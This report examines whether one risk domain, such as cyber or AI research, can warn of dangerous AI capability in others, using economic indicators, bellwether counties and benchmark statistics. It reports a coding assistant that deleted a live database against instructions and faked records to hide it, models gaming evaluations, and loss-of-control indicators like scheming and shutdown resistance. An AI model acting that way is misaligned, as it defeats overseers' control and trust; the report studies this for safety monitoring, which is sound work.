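# Choosing bellwether domains as leading indicators of dangerous AI capability

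## What it means for one risk domain to warn of the others

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and a few governments, test new models for abilities that could cause severe harm. These harms fall into several risk domains: attacks on computer systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, AI systems that act outside human control, and the automation of AI research. A bellwether domain is one that people watch because they take growing capability there as a sign that the others will follow. The term comes from sheep farming, where the bellwether was the belled animal that led the flock, so that the shepherd could hear where the rest were going.

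A bellwether domain would be useful because thoroughly testing even one domain can require laboratories, specialists and volunteers, and developers release models faster than anyone can run such tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks severe risks, cites faster releases as a reason to rely on automated tests for every model, with periodic "deep dives" such as laboratory studies to check them. Testing has also become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Some developers start with fewer domains. G42, an Emirati technology company, began with biological threats and offensive hacking, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A domain that gave reliable warning,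 much like the "artificial canaries" that researchers proposed in 2021, would help testers decide what to run on every model and when to begin thorough testing in other domains.

### Five domains

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, paired dangerous abilities with "limit evals," the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. He wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and disclosed financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Four rows of the table below follow his examples, and the row on autonomy follows OpenAI's description of a model that survives and spreads without help.

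| Risk domain | Example of a dangerous ability | What a demanding test would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A model greatly speeds up the discovery of valuable, previously unknown software flaws | Professional flaw-hunters work with the model, and testers see whether they find many more |
| Biology and chemistry | A model advises a college-educated person with no relevant expertise well enough to make and release a catastrophic weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, some with the model and some without |
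| Persuasion | A model changes far more votes per dollar than advertising or canvassing | Experts build the best AI campaign they can, and a randomised experiment compares it with older methods |
| Autonomy | A model copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources to keep running | Nobody can safely run the full test, so testers set simplified copying tasks |
| AI research | A model does the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost | Models attempt real research tasks, some of which take months and a large computing budget |

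Nuclear weapons often appear on such lists too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes nuclear knowledge beside the five domains in the table. OpenAI does not track nuclear risk as closely, partly because outsiders cannot fully study weapons development without classified information. Cyber, autonomy and AI research all draw on coding skill, so this report treats coding and cyber as one candidate.

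An AI model's skill in a domain doesn't by itself make a harm feasible, and how much else an attacker needs varies by domain. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno pictures an attacker on a ladder below a gate, which is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible. The attacker's money, staff, materials and expertise are rungs already in place, and AI can add others. A model that explains how to enrich uranium adds a rung but doesn't supply centrifuges. The same gain in ability can therefore bring a state laboratory close to being able to cause the harm while leaving a novice far from it.

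### How testers measure an ability

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that a computer can mark. An agent task gives the model a goal and tools, such as a command line. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its cyber tasks in four levels from novice to expert, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A trial with people gives the AI system to some participants and not others, and the difference in their results is the uplift. The newsletter article *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes how cyber testing moved over two years from multiple-choice questions to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system to retrieve hidden text, and then to long attacks on simulated networks.

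Simple tests can stand in for more elaborate ones mainly when they rule a capability out. If a model needs some skill to help build a weapon and fails a test of that skill, testers can conclude that it cannot yet help build the weapon. Passing the test proves much less. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not show that a model has reached it. So when a bellwether relies on simple tests, its alarm usually means that testers can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, which is weaker than showing that the capability has arrived.

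Results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets the model use tools and work in steps). It still treats the outcome as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better method. If testers put much more effort into cyber than biology, cyber capabilities will seem to advance first whether or not they do. This may be less of a problem for AI research. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google reasons that no outside group is likely to try harder than Google to automate AI research with its models, so it may count its own rate of progress as evidence.

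A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government considers risk serious and safeguards due. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or can itself complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment. Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels, and sets alert thresholds below them to flag that a model may cross them before the next full assessment. Each alert applies within one domain, so a high score in cyber is evidence of danger in cyber. A bellwether is harder to establish because it must also provide evidence about other domains. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) could not rule out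 that its Astra model had reached Critical in cyber. For cyber to be a bellwether, such a crossing would have to be evidence about risk in biology or persuasion.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify statistics by when they move relative to the economy. Building permits are a leading indicator because they tend to fall before a recession, industrial output is a coincident indicator because it falls during one, and long-term unemployment is a lagging indicator because it peaks afterward. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes both a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a research agent of superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Waiting for the lagging indicator gives certainty, but only after progress has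 been that fast for months.

A bellwether should be a leading indicator for other domains. The warning time is the time between its alarm and another domain crossing a threshold. If no other domain crosses one within a useful period, the alarm was false, and people will take the next one less seriously. The bellwether can also miss a crossing by giving no signal before it happens.

### Three requirements

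A domain can warn of the others only if testers can measure it well, capability in it rises early, and its progress correlates with progress in the others.

Players' ratings measure chess ability precisely, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, long before any machine could write a persuasive essay or plan a laboratory experiment. But Deep Blue used a specialised search through chess positions that led to none of those other abilities, so using chess as a bellwether would have raised a false alarm.

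National productivity figures change too slowly to give early warning of dangerous AI capabilities. Statistical offices measure them carefully, and they should rise if AI systems become better at most kinds of work, but businesses take years to adopt new technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reported that aggregate effects were not yet visible. A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern from the day it exists, but productivity figures will not show when that happens.

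A benchmark can also give an early signal and later stop measuring progress. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, including material that several risk domains need, and scores on it rose early. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test appeared in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. According to AISI, models in late 2023 still completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour. Since then, many leading models have scored in the high 80s on MMLU. The test is now saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes the best models, so it could not have measured the large gains in practical work that came later.

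### The candidates

The first argument for using coding and cyber as bellwethers is that a computer can quickly check whether a program passes its tests or an intrusion reaches its target. Developers can also reward success in training when they can verify it, which Musheno gives as one reason why cyber threats are materialising faster than others. Because the work takes place entirely on computers, a test can have a model do the real task and not just answer questions about it. A link to other domains is plausible too, since autonomy and AI research also consist of long tasks with tools and frequent errors. But some of these advantages are peculiar to cyber. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) allow that AI could become superhuman in cyber and mathematics long before it does so generally. In that case, early progress in cyber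 would be a poor guide to when dangerous capabilities would emerge in other domains.

The argument for watching biology rests first on the size of the harm. Karnofsky puts the plausible damage from a biological or chemical weapon in the trillions of dollars, and OpenAI warns that a novel agent of the worst class could kill millions. Biology also leaves the least time to respond because, as Chan and colleagues point out, viruses spread by themselves, while someone has to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. If testers can watch only one domain closely, this reasoning favours the one where a missed alarm would do the most harm. OpenAI also provides a small precedent for using biology as a signal, since it tests biological ability first and uses the results as a proxy for chemical ability. But severity is a reason to test biology whatever the other domains show, and it gives no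 reason to expect dangerous capability to appear there first. The need for materials and laboratory work may hold the danger back even where a model's knowledge is ahead.

Persuasion may emerge early among dangerous capabilities because a chatbot can argue from its first release, without a laboratory or special tools. Researchers can test it fairly cheaply by randomly assigning volunteers to talk to the chatbot and comparing their views with a control group's. Karnofsky suggests that a model which clearly beat professional persuaders could be a "general warning sign" of worse dangers, including AI systems that manipulate a company's own staff into bypassing security, which would link persuasion to autonomy. But a shift in volunteers' opinions may not show that a model could have political influence, which Musheno notes also requires an audience and access to platforms. Developers disagree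 about whether to set a threshold for persuasion. Google has one for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 because the risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm.

Unlike the other candidate domains, AI research could speed up progress in the rest. Once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, the improved systems can immediately be used for further research. Chan and colleagues argue that this feedback loop could bring biological and cyber risks forward dramatically. According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. Karnofsky argues that even without this feedback loop, ability in AI research should arrive before ability in other kinds of research, because developers have strong incentives to make models good at the developers' own work and software experiments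 give quick results.

AI research still has drawbacks as a bellwether. Much of the evidence is held by a few companies, and Chan and colleagues find that what these companies publish about it is incomplete and uneven. The warning might also come late, because a real acceleration in AI research would leave less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities in other domains. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also raises the possibility that automated research would speed up some abilities more than others, in which case the order in which domains advanced in the past would be a weak guide.

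Autonomy by itself is a poor candidate for a bellwether. In 2025, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research because it judged its accounts of how they lead to harm too immature. AISI's autonomy tests include simplified AI research and software tasks, so higher scores on them would be hard to separate from progress in the candidates above.

The last position is that no single domain can serve as the bellwether. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", with systems that excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, and Musheno argues that models do not become dangerous evenly as they become more intelligent. If that is right, testers should watch a panel of measures and look for agreement among them. Sarma and colleagues take this view, although they give AI research considerable weight: "Triangulation across multiple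 imperfect signals matters more than any single, definitive metric." Their panel tracks novel reasoning, the automation of AI research, economic effects, spending on computing power, and sensitive abilities such as hacking and biology. A panel guards against the failure of any one measure, but it costs more to run, which was the original problem, and someone must decide what to do when its measures conflict. Sarma and colleagues would not leave that decision to an automatic rule. They observe that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically in response to any single milestone.

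## Theory: when one domain is a good signal for another

Whether testers watch one domain or several, they need a reason to expect progress there to come before progress elsewhere. A domain's having led in the past is weak evidence on its own, because some domain would come first even if the order were random. A domain might lead because a shared cause affects it early, because progress in it causes progress elsewhere, or because testers notice its progress sooner.

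### Why one domain might move first

Better training methods and more computing power raise ability in every domain, but may do so sooner in some than in others. Coding is the usual example of an early domain, since developers can automatically verify success and reward it in training. Laboratory judgement is harder to check and may take longer to improve. Coding would then improve before biology without causing biology to improve, because the same advances drive both.

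A domain can also lead because progress in it causes progress elsewhere, as AI research could by speeding up work on all the others.

Capabilities in two domains may also rise together, with testers noticing one first. A coding test is cheap enough to run on every model, while a laboratory trial with volunteers can take months. Suppose a model becomes dangerous in hacking and biology on the same day, but the biology trial results arrive six months after the hacking result. The hacking result gives no advance warning of the biological danger, because the model is already dangerous in biology. It still has some use, since a company that trusts the link between the domains can add biological safeguards without waiting for the trial.

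Some of these explanations would hold up better than others if training methods changed. A lead that comes from a shared cause depends on which skills current methods improve first, and that order seems to have shifted already. When developers improved models mainly by training them on more text, knowledge rose early, as MMLU scores showed, and practical skill lagged. Practical coding later improved quickly as developers made more use of rewards for solving problems that a computer can check. If a future method let models learn directly from laboratory data, biology could improve first, and coding would stop being an early signal.

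A lead that comes from quicker testing doesn't depend on training methods, but better biology tests or saturation of the coding tests would remove it.

The causal link from AI research is the most likely to survive changes in training methods. Finding better methods is part of what an automated researcher does, so progress in AI research should spread to other domains whichever method is in use, even if it spreads unevenly. In *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, Moore and Shiskin (1967) argued similarly that a rational explanation for an indicator's behaviour gives some assurance that it will perform about as well in future as it has in the past. They added that an explanation should be doubted unless the historical record supports it. AI research has almost no such record yet, because developers' measures of automation are recent and incomplete.

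### How much warning an alarm gives

A simple model shows what determines warning time. Suppose general AI ability grows by doublings. One way to measure it is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. The doubling time is how long the best AI models' horizon takes to double. Testers estimate doubling times from repeated tests of coding and hacking, but the four-month and two-month figures below are only illustrations.

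The alarm sounds when the best model reaches a fixed level of general progress. The threshold in the target domain, say biology, lies D doublings further on. Then:

warning time = D × doubling time

Nobody knows D in advance, so the model treats it as a random variable with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The mean is the bellwether's usual lead, and a larger standard deviation means the two domains are more loosely linked.

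With a doubling time of four months, the mean warning is 3 × 4 = 12 months. The alarm fails if D is below zero, because biology has then crossed its threshold first. Zero is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal variable falls that low about 7% of the time. If a company needs six months to put safeguards in place, it needs a lead of 1.5 doublings. That is 0.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the company has about a 23% chance of getting too little notice, including the 7% chance of getting none.

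If the doubling time falls to two months, the mean warning falls to six months. The chance that biology comes first is still 7%, since the order depends only on D. But six months now spans three doublings, so the chance of getting less than six months of warning rises to 50%. The alarm is much less useful, even though the test is the same and the two domains are as closely tied as before.

| Assumptions | Mean warning | Chance the target comes first | Chance of under 6 months |
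|---|---|---|---|
| 4-month doublings, standard deviation 2 | 12 months | 7% | 23% |
| 2-month doublings, standard deviation 2 | 6 months | 7% | 50% |
| 4-month doublings, standard deviation 1 | 12 months | 0.1% | 7% |
| 4-month doublings, standard deviation 4 | 12 months | 23% | 35% |
| 4-month doublings, alarm set one doubling earlier | 16 months | 2% | 11% |
| 2-month doublings, alarm set one doubling earlier | 8 months | 2% | 31% |

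The third and fourth rows have the same average lead but different spreads. A bellwether that always leads by about three doublings is far more useful than one that leads by seven doublings on one occasion and falls behind on the next. An average lead is therefore little help in judging how reliable the signal is unless the spread is also given.

Setting the alarm at a lower level gives testers more time, as the last two rows show, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose an alarm counts as false when biology has not crossed its threshold within two years, or six doublings at the four-month pace. The original alarm is false about 7% of the time, and setting it one doubling earlier raises that to about 16%.

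Testing delays also shorten the warning. If two months pass between a model reaching the alarm level and anyone learning of it, the mean warning drops from 12 months to 10 at the slower pace and from 6 months to 4 at the faster one. The chance of having no usable notice rises from 7% to about 11% at the slower pace and about 16% at the faster one.

AI research fits this model poorly because it signals a change in the doubling time itself. If the alarm marks the start of a real acceleration and the next three doublings take four, two and one months, the warning time is seven months instead of twelve. AI research, the domain whose link to the others is most likely to last, may therefore leave the least time to act.

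The model puts both domains on one scale of general progress, but a biological threshold may also depend on laboratory access, which a longer time horizon doesn't provide. The model also assumes the distribution of D is known. In practice, someone would have to estimate it from a handful of past crossings, and the mean of 3 and standard deviation of 2 aren't based on such data.

### One indicator or a panel

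The other way to reduce missed alarms is to watch several indicators. Suppose each of three indicators detects 70% of real crossings and gives a false alarm in 10% of the periods when no crossing follows. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more or less likely.

If testers act when any one of the three indicators gives a warning, they miss a crossing only when all three miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time, so detection rises to 97%. But they avoid a false alarm only when none of the three gives a warning, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, so false alarms rise to 27%. If testers wait until two of the three give a warning, detection is 78% and false alarms fall to about 3%, both better than the 70% and 10% for a single indicator.

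This advantage depends on the errors being independent. If the three indicators always err together, they are equivalent to a single indicator, and either rule gives 10% and 70% again. The middle column below shows a case halfway between, where one common factor determines all three results half of the time and the results are independent the rest of the time.

| Rule | Independent errors: false alarms / detection | Half shared: false alarms / detection | Fully shared: false alarms / detection |
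|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 10% / 70% | 10% / 70% | 10% / 70% |
| Any of three | 27% / 97% | 19% / 84% | 10% / 70% |
| Two of three | 3% / 78% | 6% / 74% | 10% / 70% |

How much people should trust an alarm also depends on how often crossings happen. If a crossing follows in one period out of five, an alarm from a single indicator is right about 64% of the time. An alarm under the any-of-three rule is right 47% of the time, so more than half of these alarms are false. An alarm under the two-of-three rule is right about 88% of the time, or 74% if half of the errors are shared.

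Shared errors are a concern with AI tests. Cyber, autonomy and AI research tests all rely on coding, so a panel of them would behave much like one indicator. A model that recognises when it is being tested could distort every result at once, as could a training run that raised scores on short, checkable problems without a matching gain in real work. Adding a biology trial or a persuasion experiment would probably provide more independent evidence than adding another software test, but it would cost much more.

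The choice of rule should depend on what the alarm triggers. If it only prompts testers to study another domain thoroughly, a false alarm wastes some money and staff time, and the any-of-three rule seems reasonable. Delaying a release is expensive, so two signals are a better basis for that decision.

A panel of indicators can also give warnings in sequence. Moore and Shiskin advised against considering any single indicator in isolation, and imagined three that lead a turn in the economy by 24, 12 and 6 months, so that policymakers could prepare in stages. They also saw a use for indicators that regularly lag, which can confirm doubtful signals from others.

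### Finding signals by mapping causes

If a causal link is the best reason to trust a signal, choosing signals requires working out which abilities depend on which others. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a procedure for identifying these dependencies.

The procedure begins with an event that people want to be warned about. Its organisers then ask experts from several fields for milestones on the way to that event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, a psychologist can describe human capacities that machines lack, and the organisers can turn both kinds of answer into milestones.

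Next, the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. They may draw separate graphs and merge them in discussion, or build one together and vote where they cannot agree. Finally, they identify two kinds of milestones as canaries: those with many outgoing arrows, and bottlenecks, which are the only route to something important.

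One of the paper's two illustrations concerns election manipulation. Researchers would interview people who run online political campaigns and ask what holds them back. Suppose the answer is that voters stop replying when they realise they are talking to a bot. Language specialists would then map the skills a convincing bot needs, and a skill that many others depend on, perhaps recognising sentiment, would become the canary. Chatbots now converse fluently, so that warning would already have occurred. Such maps need updating as models pass their milestones.

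The other illustration concerns AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts to collect milestones but drew the connections themselves, and they call the result far from definitive. It yielded three candidates:

- representing a scene or sentence as separate parts that a system can recombine
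- storing and reusing memories flexibly
- reasoning about things that are not directly visible, such as intentions

All three canaries are plausible foundations for other abilities, but they are hard to measure. It would be hard to agree on a test and a pass mark for something like flexible memory.

Such a graph for the five risk domains would probably have arrows from coding skill to cyber, autonomy and AI research, and from AI research to every other domain. Persuasion might have one arrow, to autonomy, if a system could talk a company's staff into bypassing security. Biology would have few or no outgoing arrows. AI research is therefore the natural bellwether, and coding skill matters mainly because AI research depends on it. Biology would also have an incoming arrow from materials and laboratory work, so AI research capability would signal only the part of the biological risk that depends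 on the model.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes some lag between one milestone and the next, and that in some cases a canary could unlock very rapid progress, leaving little time to respond. They would rather monitor some canaries that turn out to be false than miss something important, so they suggest a low bar for what counts as one. They also worry that mapping the route to powerful AI could help people get there faster. They write that nobody can know how accurate the method is without trying it and tracking its predictions.

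### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when they wanted warning of missile launches and military build-ups. Their practice, known as indications and warning, distinguishes an indicator, which is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this practice to loss of control, in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the outcome.

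They chose seven indicators:

- scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend
- manipulation of people
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a wrong goal that happened to give good results in training
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

Six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, rate the severity of the indications. At level 0 nobody has seen any of the behaviours, and at level 1 they have appeared only in research. Level 2 applies when there are isolated incidents in real use, or when a set of research findings points to the same indicator. Level 3 applies when there are consistent patterns across several deployments, or when one system shows two or more indicators. The criteria for level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable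 harm. At level 5 control has failed and corrective measures no longer work.

The rules about two or three indicators resemble a panel and share its weakness, which is that the signals may not be independent. One of the paper's examples is a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing, and then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this pattern of behaviour as deception, self-preservation and scheming, but hiding a mistake from the operator fits all three definitions, so the three labels are not independent signals. If three indicators in a single case were enough for level 4, this incident would qualify, though the wording doesn't make clear whether the other criteria must also hold. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

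Unlike a bellwether, the scheme records how systems behave, often after release, so it is closer to a coincident indicator than a leading one. The paper acknowledges that by level 4 such systems may already be in use at scale. Because all seven behaviours had already appeared somewhere by the time of publication, the useful things to measure are how often each one occurs and whether that rate is rising. The part most worth borrowing is the practice of writing down what to watch for, and what will count as more serious, before the evidence arrives.

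### What economists required of an indicator

In 1938, the economists Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns of the US National Bureau of Economic Research described an ideal indicator of recessions and recoveries. It would have a record of at least 50 years. It would lead every recovery by the same interval, preferably six months, and every recession by a fixed interval, which could be different. It would never move erratically, its swings would be easy to see, and its connection to the economy would give confidence that it would keep working.

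No real series meets that description. Moore and Shiskin built a scoring system to compare the imperfect ones. They gave each series up to 100 points on each of six criteria and took a weighted average. The last column of the table translates their criteria to AI.

| Criterion | Weight | In an economic series | In a risk domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | 20% | Its role in explanations of the business cycle, and how much of the economy it covers | A known link between the domain and the others |
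| Statistical adequacy | 20% | Sound collection and a long, comparable record | Tests that capture the ability and stay comparable from model to model |
| Conformity | 20% | It rises in expansions and falls in recessions, with few extra turns | Scores rise with those in other domains |
| Timing | 20% | It leads, coincides or lags consistently | It crosses thresholds earlier than other domains, by a steady margin |
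| Currency | 10% | Figures appear soon after the period that they cover | Results arrive soon after the model exists |
| Smoothness | 10% | A change of direction usually marks a real turn | A jump in scores reflects ability, and not a new prompt or a changed test |

New orders for durable goods, such as machinery and cars, show how the scoring works. The series scored 75 for significance, 72 for statistical adequacy, 88 for conformity, 84 for timing, 80 for currency and 60 for smoothness, for a weighted average of 78. That was high, since the average was 62 and only four series reached 80. But the length of its warning varied widely. It led every business peak for which a comparison was possible, by a median of eight months with a standard deviation of 10.1 months, and it earned no points for steadiness at peaks. The warning-time model above is more optimistic, with a mean of twelve months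 and a standard deviation of eight.

Moore and Shiskin scored economic series on six criteria, including conformity (how faithfully a series follows the economy) and timing (how consistently it keeps its place in the order of events). Across 120 series with complete scores, conformity averaged 72 and timing only 48, the lowest of the six. Most series did much better on conformity than on timing, even though Moore and Shiskin had started with series they already thought relevant. If AI resembles the economy here, researchers will find it easier to show that the domains rise together than to show that one of them regularly rises first, as a bellwether must.

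Short records also made leads hard to estimate. The unemployment rate for married men appeared to lead business peaks by an average of 15 months, but the series began only in 1954 and covered just two peaks, which it led by 19 and 11 months. Judging by the total unemployment rate, which had a much longer record, the typical lead was closer to four months. Estimates of how far AI's cyber capability runs ahead of its biology capability will rest on records at least as short, with no older series to correct them.

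Moore and Shiskin called economic significance the "sine qua non" and would not give much weight to an indicator without it, however good its record. They couldn't find a way to measure it finely, so they gave 75 points to series that covered a large part of the economy and 50 to narrower ones. One argument for breadth was that changes in technology or taste can make a narrow series useless. For example, total retail sales should stay informative even if department stores decline. By the same logic, a measure that combines many kinds of task should outlast one that depends on a single skill, since a change in how AI models are trained could leave that skill far ahead of the rest or far behind.

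They also checked whether their system would give high scores to noise by scoring a series of random numbers as though it began at each of four different dates. The series scored zero for conformity every time. For timing, it scored zero in three cases and 26 in the fourth. Testers could run the same kind of check on any method for choosing AI bellwethers, by feeding it random scores to see whether it still identifies a leading domain.

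### Bellwether counties and the trouble with hindsight

American journalists have long looked for counties that vote for the winner in every presidential election, and have visited them before the next one to learn how it will go. A bellwether has to predict later results, so in 1975 the political scientist Edward Tufte and an undergraduate, Richard Sun, checked how counties with striking records did in subsequent elections. They found that counties that had always picked the winner had no predictive value (Tufte, 2008, *Data mining coincidences*).

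Tufte and Sun also defined "barometric" counties, whose vote came close to the national split in each election. From 1936 to 1964, 35 counties stayed within 2.5 percentage points of it in all eight elections. Gimpel, Reeves and Trende (2022), in *Reconsidering Bellwether Locations in U.S. Presidential Elections*, report that 14 of these (40%) came within 2.5 points again in 1968, another ten came within five points, and the remaining 11 missed by more. For comparison, only about 9% of all counties came within 2.5 points in 1976, and 2.4% did in 2016. The past record was therefore informative, but a forecaster who relied on one of these counties in 1968 would still probably have been off by more than 2.5 points.

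Gimpel and colleagues extended the test to 2020 and found much the same. A county that had picked the winner ten times in a row was only about three percentage points more likely than other counties to pick the next one. Counties with streaks of two or five elections were slightly less likely to do so. Barometric counties did better. Those that had matched the national vote in 2012 and 2016 had a 47% chance of matching it in 2020, compared with 2% for the others. Counties that had matched the national swing from one election to the next, whatever their usual leaning, showed no ability to do so again.

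Ballotpedia's *A recent history of presidential election bellwether counties* (2021) lists 19 counties, out of 3,143, that backed the winner of every presidential election from 1980 through 2016. In 2020, all but Clallam County, Washington, voted for the loser.

Luck produces such records more easily than people expect. Grofman and Chen, in *Bellwether counties are mostly a matter of chance*, treated each county's vote as a coin toss and calculated that about 28 counties would match the winner in seven straight elections. They assumed roughly 3,600 counties, and the actual number gives about 25. Coin tosses alone would leave only about three counties with a perfect record over the ten elections from 1980 to 2016, but there were 19, and their streaks did not last. One reason there were so many is that the winner has often carried far more than half of all counties, which makes long streaks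 more likely.

AI testers have many benchmarks to choose from, but fewer past threshold crossings to check them against than election forecasters have elections. Suppose they compare 40 benchmarks with three threshold crossings, and each benchmark had an even chance of rising before each crossing. About five benchmarks will have a perfect record by luck. If the testers then name one of the five as their bellwether, its record will look like evidence that it predicts crossings, but they only picked it because of that record. Tufte warned that commercial pressure adds to this problem, because a consultant hired to search for patterns has little incentive to report that there are none.

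Whether a county picks the winner is a yes-or-no result, so a county can have a streak of successes without ever coming close to the national vote. How near it stays to the national figure is a better test of a bellwether. Likewise, testers should learn more from how closely two domains' scores have moved together across many models than from which domain happened to cross its threshold first. But Gimpel and colleagues think most barometric counties qualify because they are politically competitive, not because their voters are especially quick to sense a change. A domain could similarly track overall AI progress, for example because it draws on an average mix of skills, and give no advance notice.

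People propose coding and cyber as bellwethers partly because they saw those scores rise early, so the same record can't confirm that these domains lead others. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify, before the next threshold is crossed, which measure is the bellwether, what score counts as a warning, which threshold in which other domain should follow, and within how many months. They would then have to count failures as well as successes. With so few crossings, it may take years to tell a real lead from a lucky one. Until then, the case for any bellwether rests heavily on whether anyone can explain why it should lead.

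## Benchmark statistics: do the domains rise together?

Threshold crossings are rare, but testers have run hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks. That is enough data to show that models good at one kind of task strongly tend to be good at others, which is one thing a bellwether needs. The scores are much less useful for determining which ability comes first.

### How closely benchmarks agree

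Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, compared pairs of benchmarks from a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. For each pair it calculated a Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two tests rank the models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Epoch used ranks because saturation distorts the relation between raw scores. The median across all pairs was 0.73. Epoch then sorted the benchmarks by hand into math, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one paragraph and 15 in another, and once swaps the within-category and cross-category medians.

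On these figures, a coding test predicts a model's rank in math nearly as well as another math test would. Epoch warns, though, that the results depend heavily on the range of models compared. The time-horizon test run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

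If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with release date and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Removing the effect of release date with the usual formula, (r − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), reduces a correlation of 0.79 to 0.42 and one of 0.68 to 0.11. The 0.8 is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, most of the agreement between categories comes from newer models being better at everything, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.68 matters far more than it looks.

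Some pairs are also based on very few models. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). A median over many pairs varies less by chance than the correlation for any one pair.

### Levels and changes

A bellwether domain has to improve before the others, and a correlation between scores cannot show that it does. Suppose testers record the best score each year on two tests, A for hacking and B for biology.

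| Year | Score on A | Score on B | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | | |
| 2 | 21 | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 | 33 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 41 | 39 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 9 | 13 |

The hacking and biology scores correlate at 0.99, with a rank correlation of 1, because both rise every year. But their yearly changes correlate at −0.98. Biology improved less in the years when hacking improved more, so someone who saw a big jump in hacking and expected one in biology that year would have been wrong every time.

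The two series alternate, and five years of data are too few to tell whether biology is following a year behind. The changes in A correlate at 0.94 with the changes in B one year later, but the changes in B also correlate at 0.94 with the changes in A one year later, so each test looks like a leading indicator of the other. Each correlation rests on three pairs of numbers.

### One dimension or several

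Researchers use principal component analysis to study many benchmarks at once. If each model is a dot on a chart of coding scores against math scores, and the dots form a thin diagonal streak, then a line along the streak accounts for most of the differences between models. A model's place on that line is nearly as informative as its two scores. This line is the first principal component. The second is at right angles to it and accounts for the remaining differences, such as some models coding better than their math scores would suggest. With forty benchmarks the chart has forty dimensions, but the procedure is the same. A component's share of variance is the share of the differences between models that it accounts for.

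Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even across benchmarks ranging from graduate-level science questions to coding and competition math, so Epoch interprets it as general capability. Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks. Epoch estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the scores look more uniform than they are.

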